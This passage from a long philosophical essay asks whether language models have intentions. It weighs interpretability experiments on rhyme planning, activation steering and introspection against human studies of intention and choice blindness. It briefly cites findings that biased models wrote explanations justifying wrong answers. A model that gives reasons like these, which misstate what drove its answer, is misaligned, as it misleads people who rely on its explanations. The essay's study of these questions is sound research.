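| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Features for end words in about half the poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Word before the article; end of first line | Strong for articles in the largest model, rare over a whole line |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | One token at the end of the first line or question | In all models, weaker in small ones |
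| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Earlier tokens where a relevant feature was active | In some programming tasks, not in the carrot couplet |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion parameters | Last word; line break | At the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |

Much of the disagreement is about what to call planning. Maar and colleagues count a successful change at the last word of the first line as evidence of planning. Ma and Rui do not credit a model with a planning site at the line break if it keeps relying on that word, but both descriptions can be true of the same model.

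Steering can also make a model do something it rarely does unaided. Hanna and Ameisen's smaller models rarely or never chose "an" correctly, but Maar and colleagues could shift the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 of their models by steering at a question mark. The pattern they added came from comparing questions with answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", so it may have carried information about the article as well as the noun. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, multiplying the noun features by five led models to write "an" where they had written "a". Noun features can therefore influence the article, but their normal activity may be too weak to do so reliably.

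An experiment can also fail to detect planning that is there. Hanna and Ameisen describe their search for rhyme features as only moderately complete, so their changes may have left some features of the original rhyme in place. Ma and Rui avoid this problem by replacing everything at a given token and layer, but their method would miss a plan spread over several tokens.

Larger models showed more signs of planning in most of these comparisons, but size is not the only cause, because Llama-3.1-70B did not use the line break at all and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did.

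### Tasks instead of words

A model's activations can also represent a task without specifying any particular word. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), Todd and colleagues (2024) extracted patterns from prompts containing worked examples of a task. Adding such a pattern, called a function vector, made a model perform the task. If the examples paired words with their opposites, for instance, the pattern should lead the model to answer "big" with "small" and "hot" with "cold".

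Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was about to give the opposite of "small", features for opposites were active at the last token of the prompt. Replacing them with features for synonyms made the model give a synonym instead. The new features came from an English prompt, but they also worked in French and Chinese. But the researchers had to amplify them to about six times their usual strength, so the experiment does not show how much such features contribute in normal use.

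A function vector, like a motor schema, leaves the details open. The vector for "opposite" does not fix the answer, which depends on the word in the prompt. This makes it more like an intention to follow a rule than an intention to write "large".

But in the Anthropic experiment, researchers changed the pattern immediately before a one-word answer. The result shows that the pattern helps select the answer, which is part of starting an action. To learn whether a task pattern also sustains an action, researchers would need to have the model write something longer, such as a translated paragraph, and change the pattern after the first few sentences.

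### Changes while the line is under way

In the carrot couplet, the Anthropic researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at one token at a time, including tokens in the second line. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were not active at the later tokens, so there was nothing there to suppress. This counts against the idea that the model re-creates the same features for every word. But the line may still have depended on "rabbit", because the results from the line break were still in the cache.

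Maar and colleagues examined in more detail how the model uses that stored information when it produces later words. At every token of the second line, two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. But they strongly affect word choice only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line.

In one couplet, the first line ends in "brick", and the second begins "And stood for years, enduring". The model normally favours "every trick" next. Steering it at the line break towards words like "rain" makes it favour "sun and rain". Maar and colleagues then left the line break alone and changed only what the two heads contributed at the word "enduring", giving them the outputs they would have had under steering. To measure the result, they used the difference between the network's scores for the two continuations. The difference was −2.60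 normally, 5.48 with full steering and 4.61 with only the two heads changed, so the heads accounted for:

(4.61 + 2.60) / (5.48 + 2.60) = 0.89

or 89 per cent of the effect. In the other three couplets they analysed, the share was between 59 and 93 per cent.

This is probably the best evidence in these studies that a stored rhyme keeps influencing a line after it has begun. The text up to "enduring" stayed the same, but information from the end of the first line still changed what came next. Frankfurt's driver coasting downhill is a fair comparison, since the heads keep attending to the rhyme but affect the output only when the next words have to lead towards it. However, the experiment covered only four couplets in one model and measured only the next token.

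Hanna and Ameisen intervened throughout the second line. When they suppressed the features that mark an approaching line ending, models above the smallest size rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time on couplets they had completed correctly before. Accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher when they instead diverted five attention heads away from the end of the first line. The text remained fluent under suppression, so general disruption probably did not cause the failure.

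A few tokens into the second line, the researchers also strengthened the features for an approaching line ending. The rhyme then came more than two tokens earlier, and the model sometimes produced several rhyming words in a row, such as "gray lay stray". These features seem to control when the model rhymes, while the stored sound controls what it rhymes with. Similarly, someone who has decided to vote for a motion still needs to recognise when to raise a hand.

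### Removing the rhyme midway

A more direct test would remove the representation of the rhyme once, partway through the line, and let the model finish. For example, after the model has written "His hunger", the experimenter could remove "rabbit" from the stored results without changing any words. The removal has to come early, because after "His hunger was like a starving" the words alone make "rabbit" likely.

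Maar and colleagues' blocking experiment suggests that a model can draw on the last word when the line break is unavailable, and the tokens for "His" and "hunger" may also hold copies of the rhyme. The experimenter should therefore remove the rhyme from every place where it affects the ending, then compare the results with two controls, one that removes the rhyme before the line starts and one that removes unrelated features.

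| Result of removing "rabbit" after "His hunger" | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The line still leads to "rabbit" as often as before | The representation had done its work by then, and something else carries the line on |
| The line loses the rhyme or takes another ending | The stored representation was sustaining the line |
| One removal has little effect, but removal on every pass changes the line | The network re-creates the representation |

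Replacing "rabbit" with "habit" at the same point would test whether the planned word guides the line. If the line then continued "was a powerful habit", the words would be adjusting to the new content. Nobody can yet do a similar experiment on a reaching hand. Such a result would also help to rule out general disruption, which would be unlikely to produce a sensible line ending in the new word.

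How the experimenter removes the representation also matters. Setting a feature to zero removes any support it gave the planned word. Driving it to a negative value, as both Anthropic and Hanna and Ameisen did in some experiments, may also push the line away from a word that nothing was sustaining.

Parts of this test have already been done. Maar and colleagues changed what the model retrieved halfway through a line, but they did not remove the rhyme from storage and then let the model finish the line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme and had the model supply only the last word, it could still produce the new rhyme after the original words. But the model had reprocessed those words with the new rhyme already in place, so the change still applied from the start of the line. The test still requires altering the stored rhyme after the model has processed the first few words normally.

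### Returning to a task under steering

Another way to look for a sustaining state is to keep steering a model off topic and see whether it returns. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to organise a closet. They added a feature for an unrelated topic to the model's activations at every token of the answer, at a strength that made the first attempts poor but left them coherent enough for the model to recover.

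In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability and added a feature for body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" It went on to explain probability, with a stray reference to a law of optics. A second model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 for relevance and the second attempt 75.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly started again in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 answers, and about half of those improved. Its recovery rate was 3.8 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for each of the four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The count includes only explicit recoveries, so it may miss others. The program also discouraged repetition, which could have helped some answers leave the unwanted topic.

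A model that returns to its task under continuous steering may be responding in large part to the text already written, although the return looks like guidance. McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model an answer that had already gone off topic and let it continue without steering. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of these corrections succeeded. Under steering, it corrected itself in only 2 to 3 per cent, and about half succeeded. Having the question and the irrelevant answer in its text could be enough for the model to recover, much as a writer may reread a paragraph and see that it has strayed off topic.

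The text after the restart is more relevant to what sustains an action. McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's own corrected text with what it wrote after they supplied an equally long opening on the right topic. They kept steering the model in both cases. The improvement was 2.1 times as large after the model's own correction, and they estimate that recent on-topic words explain only about half of the quality of the corrected text. Something else seems to help keep the answer on topic. It could be the original question, which remains available throughout, rather than a new state formed at the restart.

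They also identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their questions and answers that did not. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, so they account for only part of the recovery. Removing random features did not reduce restarts. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the recovery rate to 14.8 per cent, mainly by making restarts more common. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

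### Editing what the model has written

The text also carries information from one pass to the next, so researchers can edit the words instead of the model's features. Hanna and Ameisen did this with the articles "a" and "an". Models with more than 4 billion parameters wrote the expected noun over 80 per cent of the time when given the correct article. The best models still wrote that noun in 30 to 40 per cent of cases when given the wrong article, producing phrases like "a accountant".

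The other cases do not necessarily show that the plan was weak. A person who had said "a" by mistake might carry on with "accountant" or switch to "bookkeeper". Switching would be a sensible way to pursue the same aim, but it would count as a failure on this measure.

In a similar task, the models had to say how many animals were left. Small models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, but the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B often changed the number to match the verb. If the text said "there is", they tended to write 1, whatever the correct answer was.

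The same method could test longer written reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote explanations justifying those answers. Maar and colleagues treat this as planning because, they argue, the model must already have been considering the answer when it began the explanation. That doesn't seem to follow, because the bias was in the prompt the whole time and could have influenced each step of the reasoning even if the model hadn't settled on an answer first.

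Editing the reasoning partway through would help to separate these possibilities. Suppose a model is working towards answer B, and a researcher replaces its last few steps with equally plausible ones that support C. If the model then answers C, the written steps were sustaining the answer. If it returns to B, something outside those steps was sustaining B. The researcher would then have to remove the bias from the prompt at the same point to find out whether the source was the prompt or an answer already represented in the activations.

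## Reports of what one meant to do

People report what they meant to do after they have acted, when they also know what happened, and this knowledge can change their reports. Libet timed the urge to move by asking his participants about it, and Searle introduced intentions-in-action partly through the experience of acting. Language models can also answer questions about what they meant to write, and researchers can alter the earlier activations that these answers may depend on.

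### A beep after the button press

Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, asked people to press a button whenever they liked and then report when they had decided to press it. A beep sounded 5 to 60 milliseconds after the press, which made the press seem later than it was. The longer the delay, the later people placed their decision. At every delay except 5 milliseconds, the reported decision came after the muscles had begun the movement. Nobody can decide to start a movement that has already started, so these reports must have been wrong.

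In a second experiment, participants watched their own hand on video. When the video was delayed by 120 milliseconds, they reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than when it was not. Banks and Isham conclude that people largely infer when they decided from when they seem to have responded. The shift was only a little over a third of the delay, but the participants could also feel their hand move, so the video was not their only evidence.

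Other factors can also shift the reported time. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes how Lau and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to an area in front of the supplementary motor area 200 milliseconds *after* a movement. People then reported an earlier time for their intention than they otherwise did. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* adds that the speed of the clock hand affects the reported time. In *Temporal experience modifies future thoughts*, participants pressed a key to indicate whether they agreed with each of a series of statements, and a delayed tone followed the key press. None reported noticing the delay.

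*Do We Really Know What We Are Doing?*, Banks and Isham's follow-up, reports that the delayed tone also shifted the time at which people thought they had moved, and that it affected their judgments about someone else doing the task. An observer cannot perceive another person's decision, so the second result supports the idea that people infer when a decision occurred. But the first result is a reason not to conclude too much from errors in timing, since misjudging when one moved does not imply that one didn't move.

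The reports also contain real information. According to *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, the reported times match an increase in fast brain rhythms in areas that help form the final intention. Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, asked people to set a clock to the moment they felt they had reached a decision about a moving display. An accumulator model fitted to these times predicted how accurate the decisions were. The times were therefore very unlikely to be guesses, although deciding what one sees is different from deciding to move.

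Reports may even differ with the type of intention. When an action produces a tone, people tend to judge the two as closer together in time than they were. *The time between intention and action affects the experience of action* found that the judged time of the tone shifted more toward the action when people acted on an intention they had formed earlier than when they acted on a proximal one. How much earlier they had formed the intention made no difference.

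None of this shows that the intention to press the button had no effect. The beep came after the press, so it could not have changed what caused the press. If people work out the time of their decision partly from the beep, their reports are poor evidence of exactly when a proximal intention forms. That would be a bigger problem for Libet than for Mele.

### Claiming another person's action

People can also be wrong about whether they intended something at all. In Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley's *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), a participant and an assistant posing as another participant rested their fingers on a board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of small objects. They stopped every half-minute or so, and the participant rated how much she had intended each stop, from 0 (she had allowed it to happen) to 100 (she had intended to make it).

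On a few trials, the assistant secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" through headphones. Ratings averaged about 60 when she heard it one or five seconds before the stop, and about 45 when she heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. On trials without a forced stop, hearing an object's name did not bring the cursor closer to it, so the word probably didn't make participants steer towards the swan.

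Wegner and Wheatley propose that people feel they have caused an event when a thought that fits the event comes just before it and no other cause is obvious. Wegner later argued that conscious will is an illusion. The experiment gives only limited support to this claim. The ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, and the participant's hand was on the board, so she may reasonably have been unsure how much she had contributed. Even if the feeling of having acted is always an inference, the inference could usually be correct, as it can be when people infer from similar evidence that a ball broke a window.

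The result is a bigger problem for Searle, at least if he identifies the intention-in-action with the experience of acting. A participant could have some of that experience when another person had caused the movement, so the experience may be a judgment about what caused the movement rather than the cause itself.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's reports of their reasons in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then asked them to explain their choice. On three of these, he used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only about 13 per cent of cases, or about a quarter if we include cases where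 they later claimed to have suspected something. Many who did not notice explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings.

This effect is called choice blindness. Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it, and few people care much about a choice between two strangers' faces. The more important limitation for a theory of action is that the original choice worked normally, since the participant preferred one face and pointed to it before the swap. The explanations show that people can make up reasons without realizing it, but not that they had no reasons when they pointed.

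### Words placed in a model's mouth

A user can sometimes write the beginning of a language model's reply, called a prefill, and let the model continue from there. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used prefills in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) to study how models distinguish words they would have written from words someone else supplied.

The prompt asks the model which word it thinks of when it reads a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall. Lindsey inserts "bread" as the model's reply, then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

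Lindsey then reran the conversation, but added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the sentence about the painting. To get it, he recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to answer that it had meant to say "bread". It also made up explanations of why the word had come to mind, much as Johansson's participants did.

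Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another model judged whether each answer disowned the word. He compared several conditions:

| Pattern added | Where | Purpose or result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | The model usually disowns the word |
| The inserted word | The sentence, before the word | The model disowns the word less often |
| A random other word | The sentence, before the word | Tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect |
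| The inserted word | The later question about whether it was an accident | No similar reduction |

To compare models, Lindsey measured how much the matching pattern lowered the rate of disowning compared with no pattern or a random one, whichever gave the lower rate. He also tested whether the model could still copy the sentence word for word, in case the pattern had replaced what it was reading.

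Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. These two were also the most capable models in the study, but the models differed in many other ways, including training, so the comparison doesn't show that capability caused the larger reductions.

The experiment closely resembles Wegner and Wheatley's. In both, someone else produces the outcome, and the subject is more likely to claim it if a matching thought came before it, but not if the thought came afterwards. Lindsey had inserted the word "bread", so the "bread" pattern did not cause it to appear. When the model answered that it had meant to say "bread", its answer depended on an earlier internal state, but it was wrong about where the word came from.

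### Why a different layer mattered

The pattern reduced disowning most when Lindsey added it slightly over halfway through the network's layers. Opus 4.1 did best at two other tasks, detecting an added concept and naming one while still being able to copy a sentence, when the concept was added about two-thirds of the way through. Adding the pattern there had no effect on disowning. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of report.

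Lindsey suggests that in the disowning task, certain attention heads compare the word in the reply with the word the model had been likely to write. The query would represent the actual word, and a stored key would represent the expected one. If these heads are near the middle of the network, that could explain the difference between layers, because a pattern added two-thirds of the way through would come too late for them to read. He did not trace these heads, so this is only a possible explanation.

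It is also unclear whether the model uses a record of what it was going to write or works out afresh from the text what it *would* have written. Altering how the network represents the sentence about the painting could affect either process. If that representation now includes "bread", then "bread" becomes a more natural response to the sentence, even if the model never stored a prediction of its reply. Lindsey, who draws this distinction, also allows for a range of possibilities between the two.

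### Changing the record after the answer

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested more directly what such a report depends on. They mainly used Llama-3.1-70B, whose activations anyone can study. In one test, the model answered an open-ended request, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and then reported whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer.

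After the model had finished its answer, the researchers replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. They left the answer and its stored results unchanged. A model that had freely chosen another food could then wrongly report that someone had prefilled its answer. The researchers produced this error in all eight topics they tried, but not at every point where they made the change.

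They also produced the opposite error. When they really had prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", the same replacement made the answer look like the model's own. Across five topics, the probability the model gave to "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the stored results as holding the model's intended topic. A simpler reading is possible, because the replacement also changes what the model can retrieve about the request. An answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis, so the model could detect a mismatch without drawing on any intention. To rule this out, researchers would need to change the chosen topic while keeping the request the same. On either reading, the model made the comparison when it was about to report, using results it had stored earlier.

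### Reliability and simpler explanations

Lindsey's detection task gives some idea of how reliable such reports are. He told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. With nothing injected, none of the standard Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials. A denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing was injected, since even the best models missed most injections. A positive report is much better evidence of an injection, although zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3 per cent.

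Attempts to repeat this on other models have had mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials and no false positives in 80. The study tested only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model, and either limitation might explain the failure.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a signal in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that was not apparent from its ordinary answers. The researchers added a concept only while the model built the cache for the first part of a conversation, then asked about it later. The model almost always answered "no", but adding the concept made "yes" slightly more probable. When the model first read accurate information about introspection in AI, its sensitivity rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 per cent. This supports the claim that later passes can use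 a trace of an earlier state. But in *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, the researchers report that vague, poetic and even incorrect explanations also strengthened the signal, so the model did not need to understand how the trace reached it.

One simple explanation is that adding any concept makes a model more likely to answer "yes". *Introspection or entropy?* tests this on open models by asking unrelated factual questions, and argues that their apparent introspection does not meet Lindsey's criteria. Lindsey had run a similar check on Opus 4.1, using 20 questions whose correct answer was "no", and adding concepts did not increase its "yes" answers. The disowning task also guards against this explanation, because a general tendency to agree would not depend on which word he added.

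Another possibility is that models notice only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not alter its activations. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often classified this as an injected thought. When the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, they still failed to distinguish the two cases reliably.

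Lindsey had already proposed that the model might detect anomalies. He acknowledged that he had not directly shown that it represents its own states as such, which Singh and colleagues require for introspection in the strong sense. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes, in Lindsey's favour, that a pattern for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea that someone has injected a thought. Some further step has to connect them, but it could still be a simple detector of unusual activity.

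The criticism has less force against the disowning task, where the model has to judge whether a particular word fits what came before. A useful further test would be to mention bread earlier in the conversation instead of adding the concept to the activations. If the model then claimed the prefilled word as its own just as often, its answers would depend on whether the word was expected, regardless of why. This might be a sensible way to recognize one's own words, but it would not require representing an intention.

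### Consulting a state and being sustained by it

The experiments with prefills show that something from before an output can affect a later report about that output, but not that it was affecting the output while the model wrote. Asvin G. and Lindsey changed the cache after the answer was complete, which changed the report but could not change the answer. To test whether the stored topic had sustained the answer, they would have had to change the topic partway through the answer, as with the rhyme in a couplet.

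They did find some evidence of a continuing influence. In all eight topics, when they prefilled an answer with a topic that didn't match the open request, the model was less certain of each next token in the rest of the answer than when the same opening followed a request for that topic. This effect on confidence doesn't show that a stored choice kept the answer on topic. The explicit reports also seem to depend on something other than this confidence. When the researchers transferred only the part of the altered signal that tracked uncertainty and surprise, the reports did not change, while transferring the remainder reproduced the whole effect.

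A state can be present throughout an output without sustaining it. Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In Opus 4.1, the representation of the word was stronger than when he told the model not to think about it, but it faded to its usual level by the last layer. It was present while the model wrote the sentence but had essentially no effect on the words.

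The same thing can happen in people. If Robyn starts waving at her cat and a tremor takes over partway through, she can still truthfully say afterwards that she meant to wave. She would remember her intention accurately, but she couldn't tell from that memory what had been moving her hand.

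## Arguments over whether model states count as intentions

Even if an experiment showed that a stored "rabbit" state sustained a model's writing of a line of verse, a philosopher could still deny that the state was an intention. The philosopher could argue that it lacks other features of human intentions, or that nothing in a computer program is really about rabbits.

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, examines the first possibility most fully in a preprint, *Intention-like representations in language models?* According to the abstract on his PhilPeople page, language models have states that resemble intentions in surprisingly many respects but differ from them in important ways. He explains his reasons in his episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

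### Williams's five properties

Williams lists five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, drawing heavily on Bratman for commitment and planning. He looks for them in function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving opposites, and in Anthropic's features for words a model plans to use, such as "rabbit".

| Property | In people | In language models, according to Williams |
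|---|---|---|
| Directive function | An intention to put beer in the fridge aims to change what is there, while a belief aims to match it | Some evidence, but it depends on what a function is |
| Distance in time | Intentions range from clicking one's fingers now to retiring decades later | A fairly strong case, though it is unclear how far ahead the states reach |
| Abstraction | A dancer may intend exact movements, or just to get a well-paid job | A fairly strong case, though it is unclear how abstract the states can be |
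| Commitment | An intention settles on one of several rival options, and people do not reopen the matter without reason | The weakest point |
| Planning | Intending to go on holiday leads someone to buy tickets and rules out conflicting plans | Fairly strong for planned words |

He does not offer these as a definition. Intentions may have a cluster of features, each of which can be present to some degree, so there may be no clear answer to whether a model has intentions. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a stricter method, with separate lists of features for beliefs, desires and intentions. A state counts as an intention only if it meets the list for intentions and neither of the others. Williams's mixed result would not meet this standard, but it is more informative than a simple "no".

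Some of the five properties also matter more than others for basic deviance. Someone who could only form intentions about the next few seconds would still act intentionally, and the climber's problem would still arise for him. Directive function and commitment matter more, because Mele's proximal intention is a state of being settled on a plan that then produces the movement.

The case for abstraction may be weaker than Williams suggests. According to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, these vectors trigger a task even in text unlike the examples they came from. But *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that when vectors for the same concept came from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, they were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. More abstract patterns represented the concept more consistently across the two formats, but they came from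 different attention heads than the ones that mostly drove the model's performance. These findings strengthen the comparison between function vectors and motor schemas, but they need not count against the model having an intention, because a person also uses different motor schemas to say "small" and to tick a box beside it.

### Several end words at once

Williams's main objection is that the model's features bias it towards certain endings for the couplet without committing it to one. At the end of the line about the carrot, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are active together, and they all seem to influence what follows. If the program draws tokens at random, the couplet might end in "rabbit" on seven runs out of ten and in another word on the rest. Someone can want to spend the same holiday in Denmark, Thailand and the United States, but cannot sensibly intend all three. Williams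 allows that researchers may yet find a state that commits the model to one ending, but suspects that the architecture makes this unlikely.

Invented probabilities help show when the settling might happen. Suppose the model has written "His hunger was", and the next word is "like" with probability 0.7 or "a" with probability 0.3.

| Text so far | Line ends in "rabbit" | Line ends in "habit" | Another ending |
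|---|---|---|---|
| His hunger was | 0.695 | 0.254 | 0.051 |
| His hunger was like | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| His hunger was a | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The first row follows from the other two. For "rabbit", for example:

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695

The draw between "like" and "a", three words before "rabbit", mostly determines the ending here. So even if several endings are possible when the line begins, the choice among them need not happen at the last word.

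A critic can reply that no state inside the model settled how the line would end. A random draw produced "like", and the resulting words happened to suit one ending. We could test this by changing the line to "His hunger was like a bad". A model that was merely following the text would probably write "habit", while a writer settled on "rabbit" could still get there with "bad-tempered rabbit".

On Mele's account, being settled must precede whatever it explains. If the movement is a single token, a draw that selects it cannot also be the result of having settled on it. But with a longer unit, the draw could lead the model to settle on "rabbit" for the remaining words. The model might also have been settled from the start on something less specific, such as ending with a rhyme for "grab it". "Rabbit" and "habit" would be two means to that end, and people often begin to act before choosing between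 means. This reply needs evidence that a state for the rhyme excludes endings that don't rhyme, not just that it makes rhymes likely.

Sampling seems less important than the objection suggests. In the original experiment, Anthropic always took the most probable token, so the couplet would have ended in "rabbit" on every run. The network's features do not depend on this setting. If sampling alone prevented commitment, changing a procedure outside the network would give the model commitments. The continuing influence of the rival words gives Williams a better argument.

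People also seem to keep rival options active, at least for a time. Someone who says "slickery" has probably had both "slick" and "slippery" ready. In the stop-signal task, a process that leads to pressing the key can continue while another process is stopping it. But these examples don't show that the person *intends* both results. A speaker normally treats "slickery" as a slip, and someone trying to stop is no longer settled on pressing. Rival processes in the motor system are compatible with commitment if the person has a further state that favours one of them. Nobody has yet identified such a state in a model, so the comparison only weakens Williams's objection.

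*Intention Collapse* (2026) calls the model's whole internal state before the first token an "intention", which then collapses into a single sequence of words. For Mele, however, a state that leaves many outputs open would usually come before an intention.

Commitment also involves stability. A stored pattern in the key-value cache has some inertia because it stays the same by default. But a person's intention can survive the temptation to reconsider, and there is no evidence of that kind of resistance in a pattern that nothing has challenged.

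### Describing and directing

Suppose a user pastes in the complete carrot couplet and asks whether it scans. When the network processes the first line break, the "rabbit" feature may become active, as it would if the model were about to write the second line. But that line already exists, and the program does not use the network's prediction. Williams therefore thinks the same representation might describe the text when a model is reading and direct what the model produces when it is writing.

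This is a difference in direction of fit, and a mismatch between the state and the text could reveal it. If the pasted line ends in "wolf", a feature that predicted "rabbit" was wrong, and later processing should adjust to "wolf". If the sampler draws "wolf" while the model is writing, a directing state should help bring the line back to its rhyme. A good predictor also expects couplets to rhyme, so a return to the rhyme would not be conclusive. A return to one particular word when several rhymes fitted equally well would be better evidence.

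Given the same tokens, the network performs essentially the same computation whether a user supplied them or the model wrote them. The program running the network turns its predictions into text only when the model is writing. So whether a state directs the model's writing may depend partly on something outside the network, just as a steering wheel steers a car only when it is connected to the wheels. Researchers therefore cannot identify a directing state from one set of activations alone.

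### Functions from training or from use

On a minimal view, a state has a directive function if it plays the right causal role. Steering experiments provide evidence of such a role. On a richer view, a function also depends on history. A heart is *supposed* to pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive, so a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning.

Williams points out that this history complicates the question for language models. In basic training, a model predicts the next token of texts people have already written. Its "rabbit" state may have developed because it helped with prediction, and the state's ability to direct the model's own writing could be a side effect. In other kinds of training, the model generates text and training adjusts it according to the results, which could select states because they direct the writing. Two models with similar states might therefore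 differ in whether those states have directive functions.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training can give a model's states functions much as evolution does. They don't think it matters that natural selection works on random mutations while training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces error. Their argument supports the claim that a model's states can have the function of representing the world, but it doesn't establish whether a state that developed as the model learned to predict text has the function of directing what the model writes.

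*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes identifying a system's function by its present use rather than by its history. If people deploy a chatbot to answer questions, answering questions is its function, whatever task it was trained on. A component has a function if what it does contributes to that purpose, even if no engineer knows it exists. Roman concrete, for example, lasts in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but on this view the minerals still had the function of forming them, because the Romans wanted concrete that would survive in the sea.

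This idea could help with Williams's puzzle. The "rabbit" state helps direct the line when someone uses a model to write verse, and the same state helps predict what the poem says when someone uses the model to check one. The idea also allows for malfunction, since a state that is supposed to lead to "rabbit" can fail to do so.

But a person's intentions do not usually depend on how others use that person. On this account, if one person uses a model to write poems and another uses an identical copy only to estimate how predictable a text is, the copies' states would have different functions. The account may capture what researchers mean when they explain a product's parts, but it is less convincing for the model's own intentions. For the climber problem, the minimal view is probably enough, because we can ask whether a state controls the words according to its content without knowing why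 the state developed.

### Denials based on meaning and ownership

Searle would have rejected all these candidates, whatever they cause. In 1980, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following English instructions for matching Chinese characters. The man's answers could pass for those of a Chinese speaker, although he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a program cannot produce understanding just by manipulating symbols. Many critics replied that the man is only part of the system and that the whole system might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorize the instructions and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

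On Searle's view, a program has no intrinsic intentionality. Its states are about rabbits only in a derived sense, because people interpret them that way. The content of an intention-in-action requires that very intention to cause the movement. If a model's state has no content of its own, the movement has nothing to satisfy, however reliably the state produces "rabbit". Steering experiments could not change Searle's mind, because they show only what the state causes. Someone could accept either this objection or his answer to the climber without accepting the other.

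Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, develops Searle's distinction into an argument about moral responsibility. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the device is faulty rather than mistaken. A person who sees a dog in the yard has a thought that means something to her. Keshet's argument, slightly condensed, is:

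1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Transformer-based models have neither.
4. So they are not morally responsible for what they produce.

Keshet also treats this kind of agency as the form of free will that responsibility requires. Random sampling does not provide it, because an unpredictable output need not be anyone's choice. This seems right, but randomness doesn't rule out choice either. In the accumulator model of Libet's task, noise helps determine when people press a button, but they still press it intentionally.

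For Williams, a state shows commitment if it settles on one option and remains stable. Keshet also requires the agent to understand what it is committed to and to be answerable for it. Babies and many animals probably don't meet these further requirements, although a baby can reach for a rattle intentionally. So even if Keshet's argument about responsibility succeeds, it doesn't show that models lack the simpler kind of intention that Searle and Mele describe.

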